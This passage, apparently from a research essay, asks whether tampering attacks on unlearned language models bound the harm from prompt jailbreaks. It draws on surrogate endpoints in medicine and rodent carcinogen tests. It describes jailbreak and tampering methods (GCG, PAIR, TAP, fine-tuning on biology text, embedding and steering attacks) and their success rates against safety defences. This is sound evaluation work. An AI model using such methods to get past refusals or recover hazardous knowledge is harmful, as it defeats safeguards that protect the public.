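Tampering attacks also generally did no better than Cascade, a private attack from the company Haize Labs that prompts the model over several turns, though they tended to succeed on the same models. The comparison is uneven because the tampering attacks all used a single message, and nobody combined tampering with a conversation. But an evaluator would face the same mismatch after running a standard set of tampering attacks and then releasing the model to people who can reply to it.

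### The strongest attacks were not the best predictors

Che and colleagues claim that tampering attacks can exceed prompt attacks and can predict their success, but the evidence for each claim comes from different tampering attacks. The two biology fine-tuning attacks were more successful than the prompt attacks. The attacks whose success rose and fell with that of the prompt attacks were the gentler ones: changes to embeddings or activations, pruning, and benign fine-tuning. A clustering algorithm grouped pruning and benign fine-tuning with the prompt attacks that don't use gradients because they behaved so similarly.

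Across the eight unlearned models in the table, the correlation between the best prompt score and the best tampering score is 0.26, and it falls to zero without TAR. Using each attack's gain over the starting score, as the researchers did, the correlation is 0.41 with TAR and 0.33 without it. Eight models are too few to settle the matter, but these results give little reason to think that models more vulnerable to tampering are also more vulnerable to prompts.

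The researchers also applied principal component analysis to a grid of the gains from all 11 attacks, with a row for each model and a column for each attack. This method looks for a few combinations of columns that account for most of the variation. Three combinations accounted for 89% of it. If the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, three would have accounted for not much more than 3/11, or 27%. The researchers take this as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

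Such a pattern could have more mundane causes. Every gain is measured from the model's starting score, so a model that starts low has more room to rise under any attack. Successive snapshots from one training run also resemble each other. The analysis gives more weight to models with high unlearning scores, which reduces the first problem but not the second. The largest combination mainly separates the two biology fine-tuning attacks from the other nine, so the attacks that supply the ceiling are the ones least like prompts. Similarly, prompt attacks correlate with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, while tampering attacks correlate more weakly, both with prompts and among themselves. In the appendix, the researchers attribute the weaker correlations to different mechanisms.

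A more practical test is whether tampering results help an evaluator who already has some prompt results. Che and colleagues used linear regression to predict the worst prompt result on each model from small sets of attacks. When sets of four attacks could include tampering, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83, and the variation explained rose from about 59% to 69%.

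Part of this gain may come from how they chose the sets. They compared the best set made of prompt attacks alone with the best set of any kind. The second search included every set in the first, so it could not have done worse. It also covered many more sets, some of which could do better by luck. With one prompt attack held out, there are five ways to choose four of the remaining prompt attacks, but 330 ways to choose four from those and the six tampering attacks together.

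The researchers argue that the true benefit of adding tampering attacks is larger than they measured. Their two most effective prompt attacks had a correlation of 0.88, so an evaluator who had tried one already knew a good deal about the other. New attacks may be less like the old ones, which would make prompt results a poorer guide. This is reasonable, but an attack unlike any known prompt might also be unlike the known tampering attacks. Adding tampering did not consistently help when the goal was to predict the average success of prompts rather than the worst case.

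Tampering results were even weaker predictors of scores on a different test, the UK AISI's own test of dangerous biology. Models that do well on WMDP-Bio tend to do well on the AISI test too, with a correlation of 0.64. After the researchers removed the part of the AISI scores that WMDP-Bio scores could explain, most tampering results did not predict the rest, though pruning and benign fine-tuning were again exceptions. Tampering results on one test may therefore help forecast the effects of new attacks on that test but be much less useful for other dangerous tasks.

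### Lessons from surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have spent decades on a similar problem. A trial that waits for patients to die or have heart attacks can take many years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, something quicker such as blood pressure or tumour size. For an evaluator, the worst harm from unforeseen prompts is the true endpoint, a tampering score is the proposed surrogate, and the unlearning methods are the treatments.

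Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials*, warned against accepting a surrogate merely because it correlates with the true endpoint. A treatment's effect on the surrogate must predict its effect on the patient. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) illustrates the difference with hormone replacement therapy. The therapy lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, so many doctors expected it to protect the heart. But in a randomized trial, women who took it had more cardiac events.

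A surrogate score can mislead even when it correlates perfectly with harm. If harm always equals the score under an old treatment and twice the score under a new one, the correlation within each group is exactly 1. A new treatment that lowers the average score from 10 to 6 then looks like an improvement, but average harm has risen from 10 to 12.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a condition that rules this out. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate measurements, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the true outcome:

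P(true outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(true outcome | surrogate).

The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome. A measurement that meets the condition for one set of treatments may fail it for another. Prentice gives the example of blood pressure, which might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs but is unlikely to when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

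The unlearning results don't seem to meet this condition. Four methods have almost the same tampering score, between 0.64 and 0.66, but their best prompt scores range from 0.28 for representation rerouting to 0.39 for RMU with adversarial training. Knowing the method therefore provides information that the tampering score doesn't. A developer who chose by tampering scores would prefer ordinary RMU, at 0.57, to representation rerouting, at 0.66, although RMU's best prompt score was 0.06 higher. These are single snapshots, and the prompt scores are only the best the researchers found, so a longer search might narrow or widen some of the gaps.

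A measurement can fail Prentice's condition and still be useful. Guidance for trial designers, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, describes Prentice's 1989 criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Researchers can instead pool many past trials, estimate how each treatment changed the surrogate and the true endpoint, and use the relationship to predict the result of a new trial. But they seldom have enough trials, and the predictions can be very uncertain.

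Che and colleagues tested their regressions by leaving out all the models made by one unlearning method, fitting the regression to the others, and predicting the results for the held-out group. This is better evidence than a correlation across all 65 models, because a developer with a new defence also has to make predictions about a method that isn't in the data. The five trios of attacks with the smallest prediction errors explained between 59% and 82% of the variation, and each included at least one tampering attack. But the researchers picked those trios after seeing how all the trios performed, and every held-out group came from the same original model.

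A correlation like this can help a developer decide which of several similar models to attack first, or notice that one snapshot looks unusually weak. Without evidence that the correlation also holds for defences unlike those in the sample, it can't support a claim that a model with a new kind of defence will resist prompts.

### A property of the model or of the test?

Toxicologists have had a related argument about whether high-dose studies measure a chemical's potency in causing cancer or mostly reflect the dose the researchers chose. They often express potency as the TD50, the daily dose that would halve an animal's chance of staying free of tumours over a standard lifetime, so a lower TD50 means a more potent chemical. Potencies in rats and mice correlate strongly, and scientists had used this correlation as a major justification for extrapolating from rodents to people.

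Bernstein, Gold and colleagues (1985), in *Some tautologous aspects of the comparison of carcinogenic potency*, pointed out that the correlation would arise almost automatically. An example from the National Research Council shows why. Suppose that 10% of undosed animals develop tumours and that 50 animals receive the maximum tolerated dose. At least ten of the 50 must develop tumours for the result to be statistically significant. The share without tumours then falls from 0.90 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.889. If each extra unit of dose reduces that share by the same proportion, halving it takes

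ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.889 ≈ 5.9

times the maximum tolerated dose. At the other extreme, 49 of the 50 animals develop tumours, the ratio is 0.022, and the TD50 is 0.18 times the maximum dose. Any chemical that gives a significant result and leaves at least one animal without a tumour must fall between these limits.

The upper limit is about 30 times the lower one, while maximum tolerated doses differ between chemicals by many orders of magnitude. TD50s must therefore follow the maximum dose fairly closely. Since a chemical's maximum dose is usually similar in rats and mice, its TD50s in the two species will be similar too. If TD50s were scattered at random between the limits, their correlation with the maximum dose on a logarithmic scale would be 0.965. The actual correlation for 191 carcinogens was 0.918.

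Gaylor and Gold (1995), in *Quick Estimate of the Regulatory Virtually Safe Dose*, estimated a chemical's "virtually safe" dose by dividing its maximum tolerated dose by 740,000. This is the dose at which regulators' methods put the lifetime cancer risk below one in a million. For a chemical with a maximum tolerated dose of 74 milligrams per kilogram per day, the estimate is 0.0001 in the same units. For 134 of 139 rodent carcinogens, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the figure calculated from a two-year study. Gaylor and Gold judged it about as precise as the study itself, and questioned whether a two-year study was worth doing just to produce that number.

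The shortcut cannot show whether a chemical causes cancer, so that still requires an animal study. Gaylor and Gold tested the shortcut on chemicals already known to cause cancer in rodents, and the National Research Council noted that the maximum tolerated dose does not predict which chemicals are carcinogens.

An equally crude shortcut works for most of the unlearned models. Subtracting 0.05 from the original model's score of 0.70 gives an estimate of 0.65, which an evaluator could have calculated without tampering with anything. This is within 0.08 of the best tampering score for seven of the eight methods, and within 0.06 for all of those except RMU. It is far too high for TAR, which scored 0.36 after tampering. So the shortcut works when the knowledge has survived unlearning, just as Gaylor and Gold's works for chemicals that cause cancer, but an evaluator has to tamper with a model to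 learn whether its knowledge has survived.

The National Research Council considered the two sides of the toxicologists' correlation separately. One side is partly an artefact of the test's design, because a carcinogen that is very weak relative to its toxicity would produce no significant result even at the maximum dose and so would never enter the data. The other side is harder to explain this way, because a chemical that caused tumours at doses far below the maximum would show up, and such chemicals seemed to be rare. The council's committee listed 18 likely candidates and was able to examine 14. Five fell outside the expected range, but none by much more than a factor of ten. Toxicity and cancer may really be connected, for instance because cells divide to replace those that a chemical kills, and division can make DNA damage permanent.

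The upper end of the range for tampering is largely predetermined, because an attack that releases knowledge can't release more than the original model had. Scores far above 0.70 would have suggested that fine-tuning was teaching the model something new. The lower end is an empirical finding, because scores after a few updates could have stayed near 0.25 if the unlearning methods had removed the knowledge. For seven of the eight methods, they were far higher.

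TAR's result is harder to interpret. Che and colleagues dismiss its resistance because the model had lost most of its ability to write fluently. But the gradient-difference model was almost equally incoherent, and tampering still raised its score to 0.67, so poor fluency alone can't explain why TAR held at 0.36.

For most of these models, then, the upper bound mainly measures the model they were all derived from. It shows that the knowledge survived, but it is much less informative about how well each method keeps that knowledge from people who can only type prompts.

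The two sides of the rodent dispute never fully agreed. Defenders of the correlation replied with statistical tests that they said showed it was not an artefact. Freedman, Gold and Slone (1993), in *How tautological are inter-species correlations of carcinogenic potency?*, reviewed the arguments and concluded that at least 80% of the correlation was an artefact. They allowed that there might be some basis for extrapolating from rodents to people, but thought this correlation had little bearing on that question. Bernstein and colleagues had also said that their criticism did not rule out such extrapolation.

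### Evidence from other models

Che and colleagues acknowledge that models with a different ancestor may behave differently. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues later studied a wider range of models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025). They found that prompt techniques that worked better on their own also tended to work better when combined with fine-tuning, though they caution that they had few data points. This correlation is across prompt techniques, so it does not show whether the models most vulnerable to tampering are also the most vulnerable to prompts. Toolkits such as *TamperBench* (2026), which applies a standard set of tampering attacks and measures both harmfulness and general ability, should make it easier to repeat the comparison on many models.

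Anyone who does so will have to watch for the problem that Bernstein and colleagues identified. For example, three original models might score 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 on a test where guessing gives 0.25. If, after unlearning, fine-tuning restores each model to about its original score and prompts recover a random 20% to 50% of its original margin above guessing, the best prompt scores will lie between 0.28 and 0.33 for the first model, 0.32 and 0.43 for the second, and 0.36 and 0.53 for the third. Tampering and prompt scores will tend to rise together, even though the tampering scores don't predict what share of each model's knowledge prompts can recover. To avoid mistaking this for prediction, researchers would need to compare several defences on each original model and check whether the correlation holds within each group.

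## Whether tampering covers everything a prompt can do

The upper bound depends on coverage, the premise that the worst tampering attack does at least as much harm as the worst prompt. In practice, testers use only some kinds of tampering, so coverage has to hold for those kinds, and that depends on whether the testers change embeddings, weights or activations.

### Free choice of embeddings

Coverage is easiest to prove for attacks that replace a prompt's embeddings. A model turns a 20-token prompt into 20 vectors, each from a fixed table with one entry per token. A tester who can choose any 20 vectors can choose those same ones, so

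M(20-token prompts) ≤ M(any 20 vectors).

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) ranks methods of controlling a model in the same order. Ordinary prompts are the least expressive, freely chosen embeddings come next, and "prefixes", which also set activations in the later layers, are the most expressive.

The guarantee applies only to prompts of the same length, so twenty free vectors might achieve less than a 2,000-token prompt containing a long conversation or a scientific paper.

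The inequality also holds in only one direction. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector that kept a model reasoning until it hit a limit of 4,000 tokens. This happened on all 50 maths problems in a first test, compared with 2% of them without the vector. When the researchers replaced the vector with the nearest real token, the attack stopped working. Tampering did more here than the nearest real token did, which is consistent with tampering covering everything a prompt can do. The result doesn't show that no prompt could have the same effect, because a prompt whose embeddings are further from the vector might work better.

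The extra reach can be very large. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights can approximate any of a broad class of smooth functions, given the right vectors in its prompt. Everything specific to the task must come from those vectors, because the network has had no training. A tester with enough free vectors could therefore in effect write the answers into the prompt and then attribute them to the model. Che and colleagues limited this problem by requiring a single change to work for every question.

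Text prompts are much less flexible than embeddings. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some sets of questions, no model with fixed weights can produce every possible set of answers through text prompts of limited length. For example, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens, but 400 four-choice questions have 4^400, or about 10^241, possible answer keys. Almost all of those keys therefore have no 20-token prompt that produces them. This count doesn't limit embeddings, because they can vary continuously.

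Unrestricted embedding attacks thus cover prompts of the same length, but the upper bound they give may be far too high to be useful. Allowing only small changes to the embeddings could lower the bound, but the attacks would then no longer be guaranteed to cover all those prompts.

### Small changes miss paraphrases

The best evidence on small embedding changes comes from adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it to refuse anyway. Text attacks make this slow because each one requires a long search. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used embedding attacks instead and cut the computation by a factor of at least 299. They capped the change to each token's embedding at 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length, depending on the model.

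They concluded that robustness to these continuous attacks can carry over to text attacks. After the training, three kinds of text attack generally succeeded less often. Across versions of one model, Gemma, they also found a correlation of 0.99 between robustness to embedding attacks and robustness to GCG, an attack that adds an optimized string of tokens to a request. That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a standard test would give for just four data points.

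The paper also reports that an attack called PAIR, in which another language model keeps revising the prompt, still often succeeded against two of the trained models. Adversarially trained models tended to refuse requests phrased like their training data but accept the same requests in another style. One model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed to "Could you please tell me a story?", and harmful requests showed the same pattern.

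*MIXAT* (2025) tested the claim against more attacks. It used the 2024 team's public code to train Llama 3 8B on continuous attacks, then tested the model on 40 harmful requests from a standard set. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded. The last column is for the paper's own method, which applies small embedding changes to both harmful requests and paraphrases of them.

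| Attack | No added defence | Trained on continuous attacks | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimized string of tokens (GCG) | 47.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Persuasive rewording (PAP) | 45 | 30 | 0 |
| Revision by another model (TAP) | 47.5 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Revision by another model (PAIR) | 67.5 | 70 | 2.5 |
| At least one of six attacks or a direct request | 90 | 82.5 | 25 |

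Continuous training eliminated compliance with direct requests, but at least one text attack still succeeded on 33 of the 40 requests, down from 36 before training. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because continuous training greatly reduced the success of GCG, the attack behind the 0.99 correlation. It had little or no effect on the two attacks that repeatedly revise the request.

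Distances between embeddings help to explain this. Two embeddings of average length at right angles are about 1.4 times that length apart, which is 14 to 28 times as far as the 2024 attack could move an embedding. Small changes to a request's embeddings therefore can't usually turn one word into another, let alone produce a paraphrase with more words in a different order. If the tester perturbs only the original request, the attack doesn't search the region where the paraphrases lie.

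*MIXAT* doesn't report how well embedding attacks did against the trained Llama model, so its results are not a direct counterexample to the upper bound. But a tester who relied on the same small changes would be using the attack the model had learned to resist, and would probably report a low upper bound.

Mixed training did much better because it covered more of the relevant region. Training on paraphrases and embedding changes separately left 37.5% of requests open to at least one attack, while combining them left 25%. However, some of this resistance came from refusing more of everything. The mixed model complied with only 40% of 250 harmless requests, compared with 98% for the undefended model.

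The comparison also depends on how testers run an attack. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against the Zephyr model after continuous training, and on 40% after an older method that trains on text attacks. *MIXAT* reports nearly the reverse for publicly released versions of the two models, 42.5% and 7.5%.

### A prompt as a change to the weights

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, but *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a prompt can affect part of a model exactly as a small change to its weights would.

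A language model consists largely of repeated blocks. In each one, an attention layer gathers information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the vector for each token. Take one token of a user's question. Let **a** be the vector that attention passes to the network when the question stands alone, and let **a′** be the vector when some other text, the context, comes before it. The network starts by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, W. For an altered network to do without the context what the original does with it, the change ΔW must satisfy

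(W + ΔW)**a** = W**a′**.

The smallest change that does so is

ΔW = W(**a′** − **a**)**a**ᵀ ÷ ‖**a**‖².

Multiplying ΔW by **a** gives W(**a′** − **a**), which is exactly the difference the context made. Every row of ΔW is a multiple of **a**ᵀ, so ΔW is a rank-1 matrix. In most models, the blocks also carry their inputs forward unchanged. Exact equivalence in these models also requires an added vector, which the researchers compare to the vectors used in activation steering.

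They checked the result on a ten-layer model trained on simple regression problems. The altered model without the context matched the original model with it to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the original theorem to every token position, every block, and the layer arrangement most current models use. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proved a version for blocks like those in Google's Gemma models.

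Even if every prompt is equivalent to a weight change, that change, ΔW, depends on both **a** and **a′**, so it differs from one token to the next and from one context to another. The equivalence therefore doesn't settle whether fine-tuning can do everything a prompt can.

For example, let W be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and let **a** be (1, 0). Suppose one prompt turns **a** into (1, 2) and another turns it into (3, 0). A rank-1 change to W can reproduce either prompt's effect on **a**, but no single matrix can send **a** to both places. A change that matches a prompt's effect on one token can also be wrong for another token in the same prompt. The change that sends (1, 0) to (1, 2) leaves (0, 1) where it was, so it is wrong for a second token that the prompt would have moved from (0, 1) to (1, 1).

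Reproducing a 500-token answer from a model with 32 blocks could take up to 500 × 32 = 16,000 separate changes. Fine-tuning, by contrast, produces a single set of weights for the whole answer and for every other request. Innocenti and Achour acknowledge that their analysis covers only one step of generation.

A fixed weight change can still be a good approximation. Dherin and colleagues fitted a single change to imitate the same context across between 1 and 100 queries, then tested it on 100 others. The imitation improved as they fitted it to more queries. But they used a one-layer model doing linear regression, with one context at a time, so the result gives little indication of whether one fine-tuned chatbot could imitate the effects of millions of different prompts.

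The theorem also does not help a tester find the effects of unknown prompts, because computing ΔW for a prompt requires **a′**, which the tester gets by running the model on that prompt.

### What fine-tuning can do that prompts can't

Research on what different methods can make a model compute gives better evidence that tampering covers everything a prompt can do. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) shows that learned embeddings and prefixes are more expressive than text but strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning.

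The argument concerns attention, which gives each token a share of a total of 1. Suppose two tokens of a question have shares of 0.6 and 0.4. If a prefix takes half of the total, those shares drop to 0.3 and 0.2, but their ratio is still 3 to 2. Within that layer, the prefix can add its own contribution to the result, but it can't make the second token count for more than the first, which fine-tuning can do.

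The limit is less strict for a whole model than for one layer. A prefix that alters one layer's output also alters the next layer's input, so the ratios there may change. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) also found that the overall pattern of attention moved further from the original as the prefix got longer, because the prefix took up more of the total attention.

Two other papers support the same ranking. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) reports that some models can't memorize certain sets of two examples through a learned prompt of any length, but can through fine-tuning. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a model trained to predict the flips of coins with any bias. Researchers then tried to adapt it to a situation with only two possible coins. Learned prefixes improved its predictions but couldn't make them optimal.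 This is probably because a run of flips can move the model's estimate of how often a coin lands heads to about 20% or about 80%, but can't limit the estimate to those two possibilities. Fine-tuning can change how the model draws conclusions from the flips.

Some theorems seem to suggest otherwise. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) reviews a proof that models with suitable prefixes can approximate any continuous function from one sequence to another. Yu and colleagues explain that such proofs can rely on a specially designed model, whereas a tester has to work with an existing one.

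These results compare the best possible weights with the best possible prefix. They make it plausible that some fine-tuned version of a model would be at least as harmful as the original with any given prompt. This is trivially true in the extreme case, because a tester could train the model to recite any dangerous text, although the danger would then come from the training data. The results don't show that 50 updates on a few hundred biology passages will produce such a version, or that the version will give its most harmful answers when someone asks a plain question.

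### Information that the user supplies

The clearest case of fine-tuning failing to cover what a prompt can do is in models that never learned the dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological threats. The filter for the main phase of training removed about 8% of the documents.

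The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology. Earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps, but the filtered models still did poorly on questions about the subject. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which had restored a lot of knowledge in the models that Che and colleagues tested, made no difference. An evaluator could reasonably have concluded that the models had little knowledge to recover and set a low ceiling on misuse.

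But a user can put information missing from a model's training into the prompt. The researchers wrote another test, of 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Fine-tuning on related material for 10,000 steps had not achieved this.

Circuit breaking, a version of the representation rerouting that Che and colleagues tested, had the opposite strengths. It disrupts a model's processing of hazardous topics, so the model answered badly even when given the abstract, but fine-tuning soon undid the effect.

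| Defence | Fine-tuning alone | Abstract in the prompt alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Largely held | Failed | Failed |
| Circuit breaking | Failed | Held | Failed |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Largely held | Held | Failed |

The bottom row causes the most trouble for a tester. Fine-tuning and the abstract each failed against the combined defence when tried alone, and only running them together revealed the weakness. A tester who ran them separately would have reported a low score for each. Someone with open weights could combine the two attacks, while a user of a hosted model would normally have only the prompt.

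The open-book test may measure little harm, because the researchers designed its questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. The model therefore told users nothing that they couldn't have read themselves. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, which people can use without a model. A more capable model might combine several papers or adapt a published method, and a test of reading comprehension wouldn't measure that. A user might also get the missing information from a second model and split the task between them. Evaluators therefore have to decide whether "harm" means everything in the output or only what the model adds to the user's own resources, though fine-tuning a model and then asking it closed-book questions measures neither.

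They also found that attacks on the filtered models' activations raised scores on multiple-choice questions but not on a version that hid the answer options, so a higher score after tampering may not reflect more knowledge. The researchers suspect that the attacks taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. One such trick, choosing the longest answer, scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%.

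### Where prompting beat steering

Activation steering changes less than fine-tuning does, so it covers even less of what a prompt can do. Someone who could set every activation separately for each token could copy whatever activations a prompt produces, but most testers add only one fixed vector.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours, mainly using Llama 3.1 8B. Each steering vector was the model's average activations at one layer on prompts that encouraged a behaviour, minus the average on prompts that didn't. The competing prompt just told the model what to be. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

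Prompting scored 89.1 and steering 51.4 at imitating public figures such as Marie Curie. For stock characters such as pirates, the scores were 88.7 and 67.1. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits (90.8 to 87.9) and on misaligned behaviours such as deception and sycophancy (71.3 to 69.4).

Bas and Novak think the difference lies in what each behaviour requires. A vector can make a model more deceptive or more outgoing in general, but answering as Marie Curie requires different facts for different questions. A prompt that names her lets the model draw on whichever facts it needs, while the vector pushes every answer in the same direction. As the steering coefficient increased, answers also became less coherent and less relevant, while expression of the trait rose at first and then fell.

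Answering a request for dangerous technical help involves both kinds of behaviour. The model's willingness to answer resembles a personality trait, which steering can shift, but a useful answer depends on knowledge. A tester who steers a model towards compliance and then asks a vague question may get an enthusiastic but useless reply. Combining steering with prompting is the more relevant attack for a tester, but the study compared the two with each other, so it doesn't show how well they would work together.

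### Timing and route of exposure

High-dose tests in toxicology also leave gaps, because exposures differ in more than dose. Rats in the standard study first receive the chemical at about six weeks old, while people may be exposed from conception onwards. Huff, Jacobson and Davis (2008) argued in *The Limits of Two-Year Bioassay Exposure Regimens for Identifying Chemical Carcinogens* that such studies can miss effects of exposure in the womb. Raising the dose doesn't solve this problem, because the rats are still first exposed weeks after birth.

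Of about 600 two-year studies by the US National Toxicology Program, only seven had included exposure before or around birth. Studies without such exposure can miss harms, and the best-known example is diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone that caused cancers in people whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. Huff and colleagues also objected that studies stop too soon. They equated a two-year-old rat with a person of 60 to 65, and noted that 80% of human cancers occur after 60.

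Some of their evidence doesn't isolate the effect of timing. In a study of genistein, a plant chemical that resembles oestrogen, every exposed group's exposure started at conception and lasted until weaning, 20 weeks or two years. Only the two-year group developed more tumours. Since no group's exposure started after birth, the study can't show that exposure in the womb made any difference. The European Food Safety Authority and the US Food and Drug Administration disputed the first of the two positive studies on another of their examples, the sweetener aspartame.

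The route of exposure can also matter. Rats given toluene by mouth for two years, then observed for six more months, developed more tumours of several kinds. Rats and mice that inhaled it for two years did not. Huff and colleagues attributed the difference to the extra six months. But the studies also differed in route and rat strain, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

Wider exposure also does not always reveal more harm. Rats exposed to the food preservative TBHQ from conception until nearly 30 months old showed no detectable increase in cancer, and mammary tumours became less common.

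The two-year design has practical advantages, which its critics acknowledged. It is quicker and somewhat cheaper, and toxicologists have decades of data on how many tumours untreated rats develop in that time. These are good reasons to keep a standard test, but they don't show that its results apply to exposures it leaves out. The critics proposed adding exposure in the womb and observing the rats for longer.

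Fine-tuning a model can miss what it could do with a document supplied in the prompt, roughly as giving adults a high dose can miss the effects of exposure in the womb. More fine-tuning or a higher dose doesn't replace the missing condition, so the obvious remedy in both fields is to test that condition directly.

### Adding every prompt

A tester can guarantee coverage by combining tampering with prompting. Let H(*t*, *p*) be the harm from making alteration *t* and then using prompt *p*, and let *t*₀ mean making no alteration. If the tester's attacks include *t*₀ and every prompt a user could send, with any documents or tools that the user could add, then

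max over *t* and *p* of H(*t*, *p*) ≥ max over *p* of H(*t*₀, *p*).

This holds for every model and every measure of harm, and it doesn't depend on tampering. The proof uses only the unaltered model and the fact that the worst prompt is no worse than itself. Coverage becomes trivial, and all the difficulty is in the search. The tester, who already had too many prompts to try, must now look for the worst combination of a prompt and an alteration.

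Tampering can still make that search easier. Suppose an alteration *t*\* makes every prompt at least as harmful as before. Evaluators then need to search only the altered model, and if that model helps fully when asked plainly, a few prompts may be enough. This assumption is much stronger than trivial coverage, but evaluators can test it by running known prompt attacks on both versions of the model and looking for any that produce more harmful output from the original. One clear exception would refute the assumption, although finding none among a few dozen attacks wouldn't prove it.

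If the assumption fails, no general shortcut is guaranteed for the search for prompts. Yu and colleagues show that deciding whether a text prompt of limited length can make a given model perform a task well enough is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. This holds even when the task is a single question with a single correct answer, and finding the best prompt is at least as hard. However, the result describes the worst case, and the proof uses models built to encode logic puzzles, so finding prompts for an ordinary chatbot may be much easier.

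Attackers face this difficulty too, but they need only a prompt that works, not the best one, and they can check it by running it. A tester who wants an upper bound has to rule out every better combination, and failed attempts can't do that by themselves, however many there are.

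## Whether the tester found the worst case

A tampering attack can fail because the model is safe or because the tester searched poorly. The failure is more reassuring if the attack would usually have worked on a vulnerable model. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model's hazardous knowledge is gone or only hidden. If the attack uncovers hidden knowledge 90% of the time, a failure cuts the chance that the knowledge is still there from 50% to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%. If the attack uncovers it 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.40 ÷ 0.90, or about 44%.

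Nobody can measure the search shortfall directly, but testers can sometimes prove that it exists and is at least a certain size. They do this with methods developed by researchers who attacked image classifiers.

### How defences fooled the search

Attackers can often make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. They usually find the change by following the classifier's gradients.

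*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from that year's papers at a leading machine-learning conference. Their developers had argued that they held up even against attackers who could see the whole model. Seven of the nine relied on making the gradients useless. Some processed the image with a step that has no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some used such long chains of computation that the gradients shrank to nothing or exploded. Images that could fool the classifier still existed, but the usual search, which follows the gradients, couldn't find them.

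Athalye and two colleagues adapted the search to each defence. When a defence cleaned up the picture first, for example, they calculated gradients as if the cleaning had left the picture unchanged, a close approximation because it changed so little. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, without making larger changes to the pictures than the original papers allowed. One of the other two defences trained the classifier on attacked images. That classifier still labelled 47% of the pictures correctly under attack, and the defence's original evaluation had included all the checks that Athalye and colleagues recommended.

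Those checks flag results that a competent search could not produce. The table lists four of them, plus one from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defences. It also gives a version of each check for tampering.

| Check | Reason | Version for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker with more access does at least as well | The attacker can ignore the extra access | Tampering should at least match the best known prompt |
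| Success doesn't fall when larger changes are allowed | Smaller changes are still allowed | Permission to train for longer should not lower the best score |
| Unlimited change always succeeds | The attacker can swap in a different picture | Training on the test's own answers should bring the score close to 100% |
| Random changes don't beat a guided search | Guidance should help | Randomly altered weights should not beat fine-tuning |
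| Doubling the search effort eventually stops helping | The search has found what it can | More runs should stop raising the best score |

The first two checks can also measure part of the shortfall. If every attack in class A also belongs to class B, then M(B) ≥ M(A) ≥ m(A). So if the tester finds that m(A) is higher than m(B), the search of B fell short by at least m(A) − m(B), ignoring measurement error. On the original Llama model, the best prompt beat tampering by 0.04, so tampering's shortfall was at least 0.04.

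The second check concerns the largest change the tester is allowed to make. It doesn't imply that a steering coefficient of 8 will do more harm than one of 4. A high score on the third check shows only that the training procedure works. If the score were low, it would show that the procedure is broken and that its other failures mean little.

Passing every check doesn't prove that the search was good, and the 2019 checklist warns that some useless defences would probably pass all its tests.

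### Prompts that nobody had tried

Searching for attacks is harder on language models than on image models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that gradients are a poorer guide for text because it changes a whole token at a time, while pixels can change by tiny amounts. The goal of the search is also hard to specify because "harmful" has no exact definition. Many testers ask another language model to judge the output, but a strong attack may fool the judge too, in which case the tester records a successful attack as a failure.

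One way to test a search is to give it problems with known solutions. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues used brute force to find inputs that worked, then checked whether the automated attacks of the time could find them. The attacks often failed, so their failure on other models was poor evidence that those models were safe.

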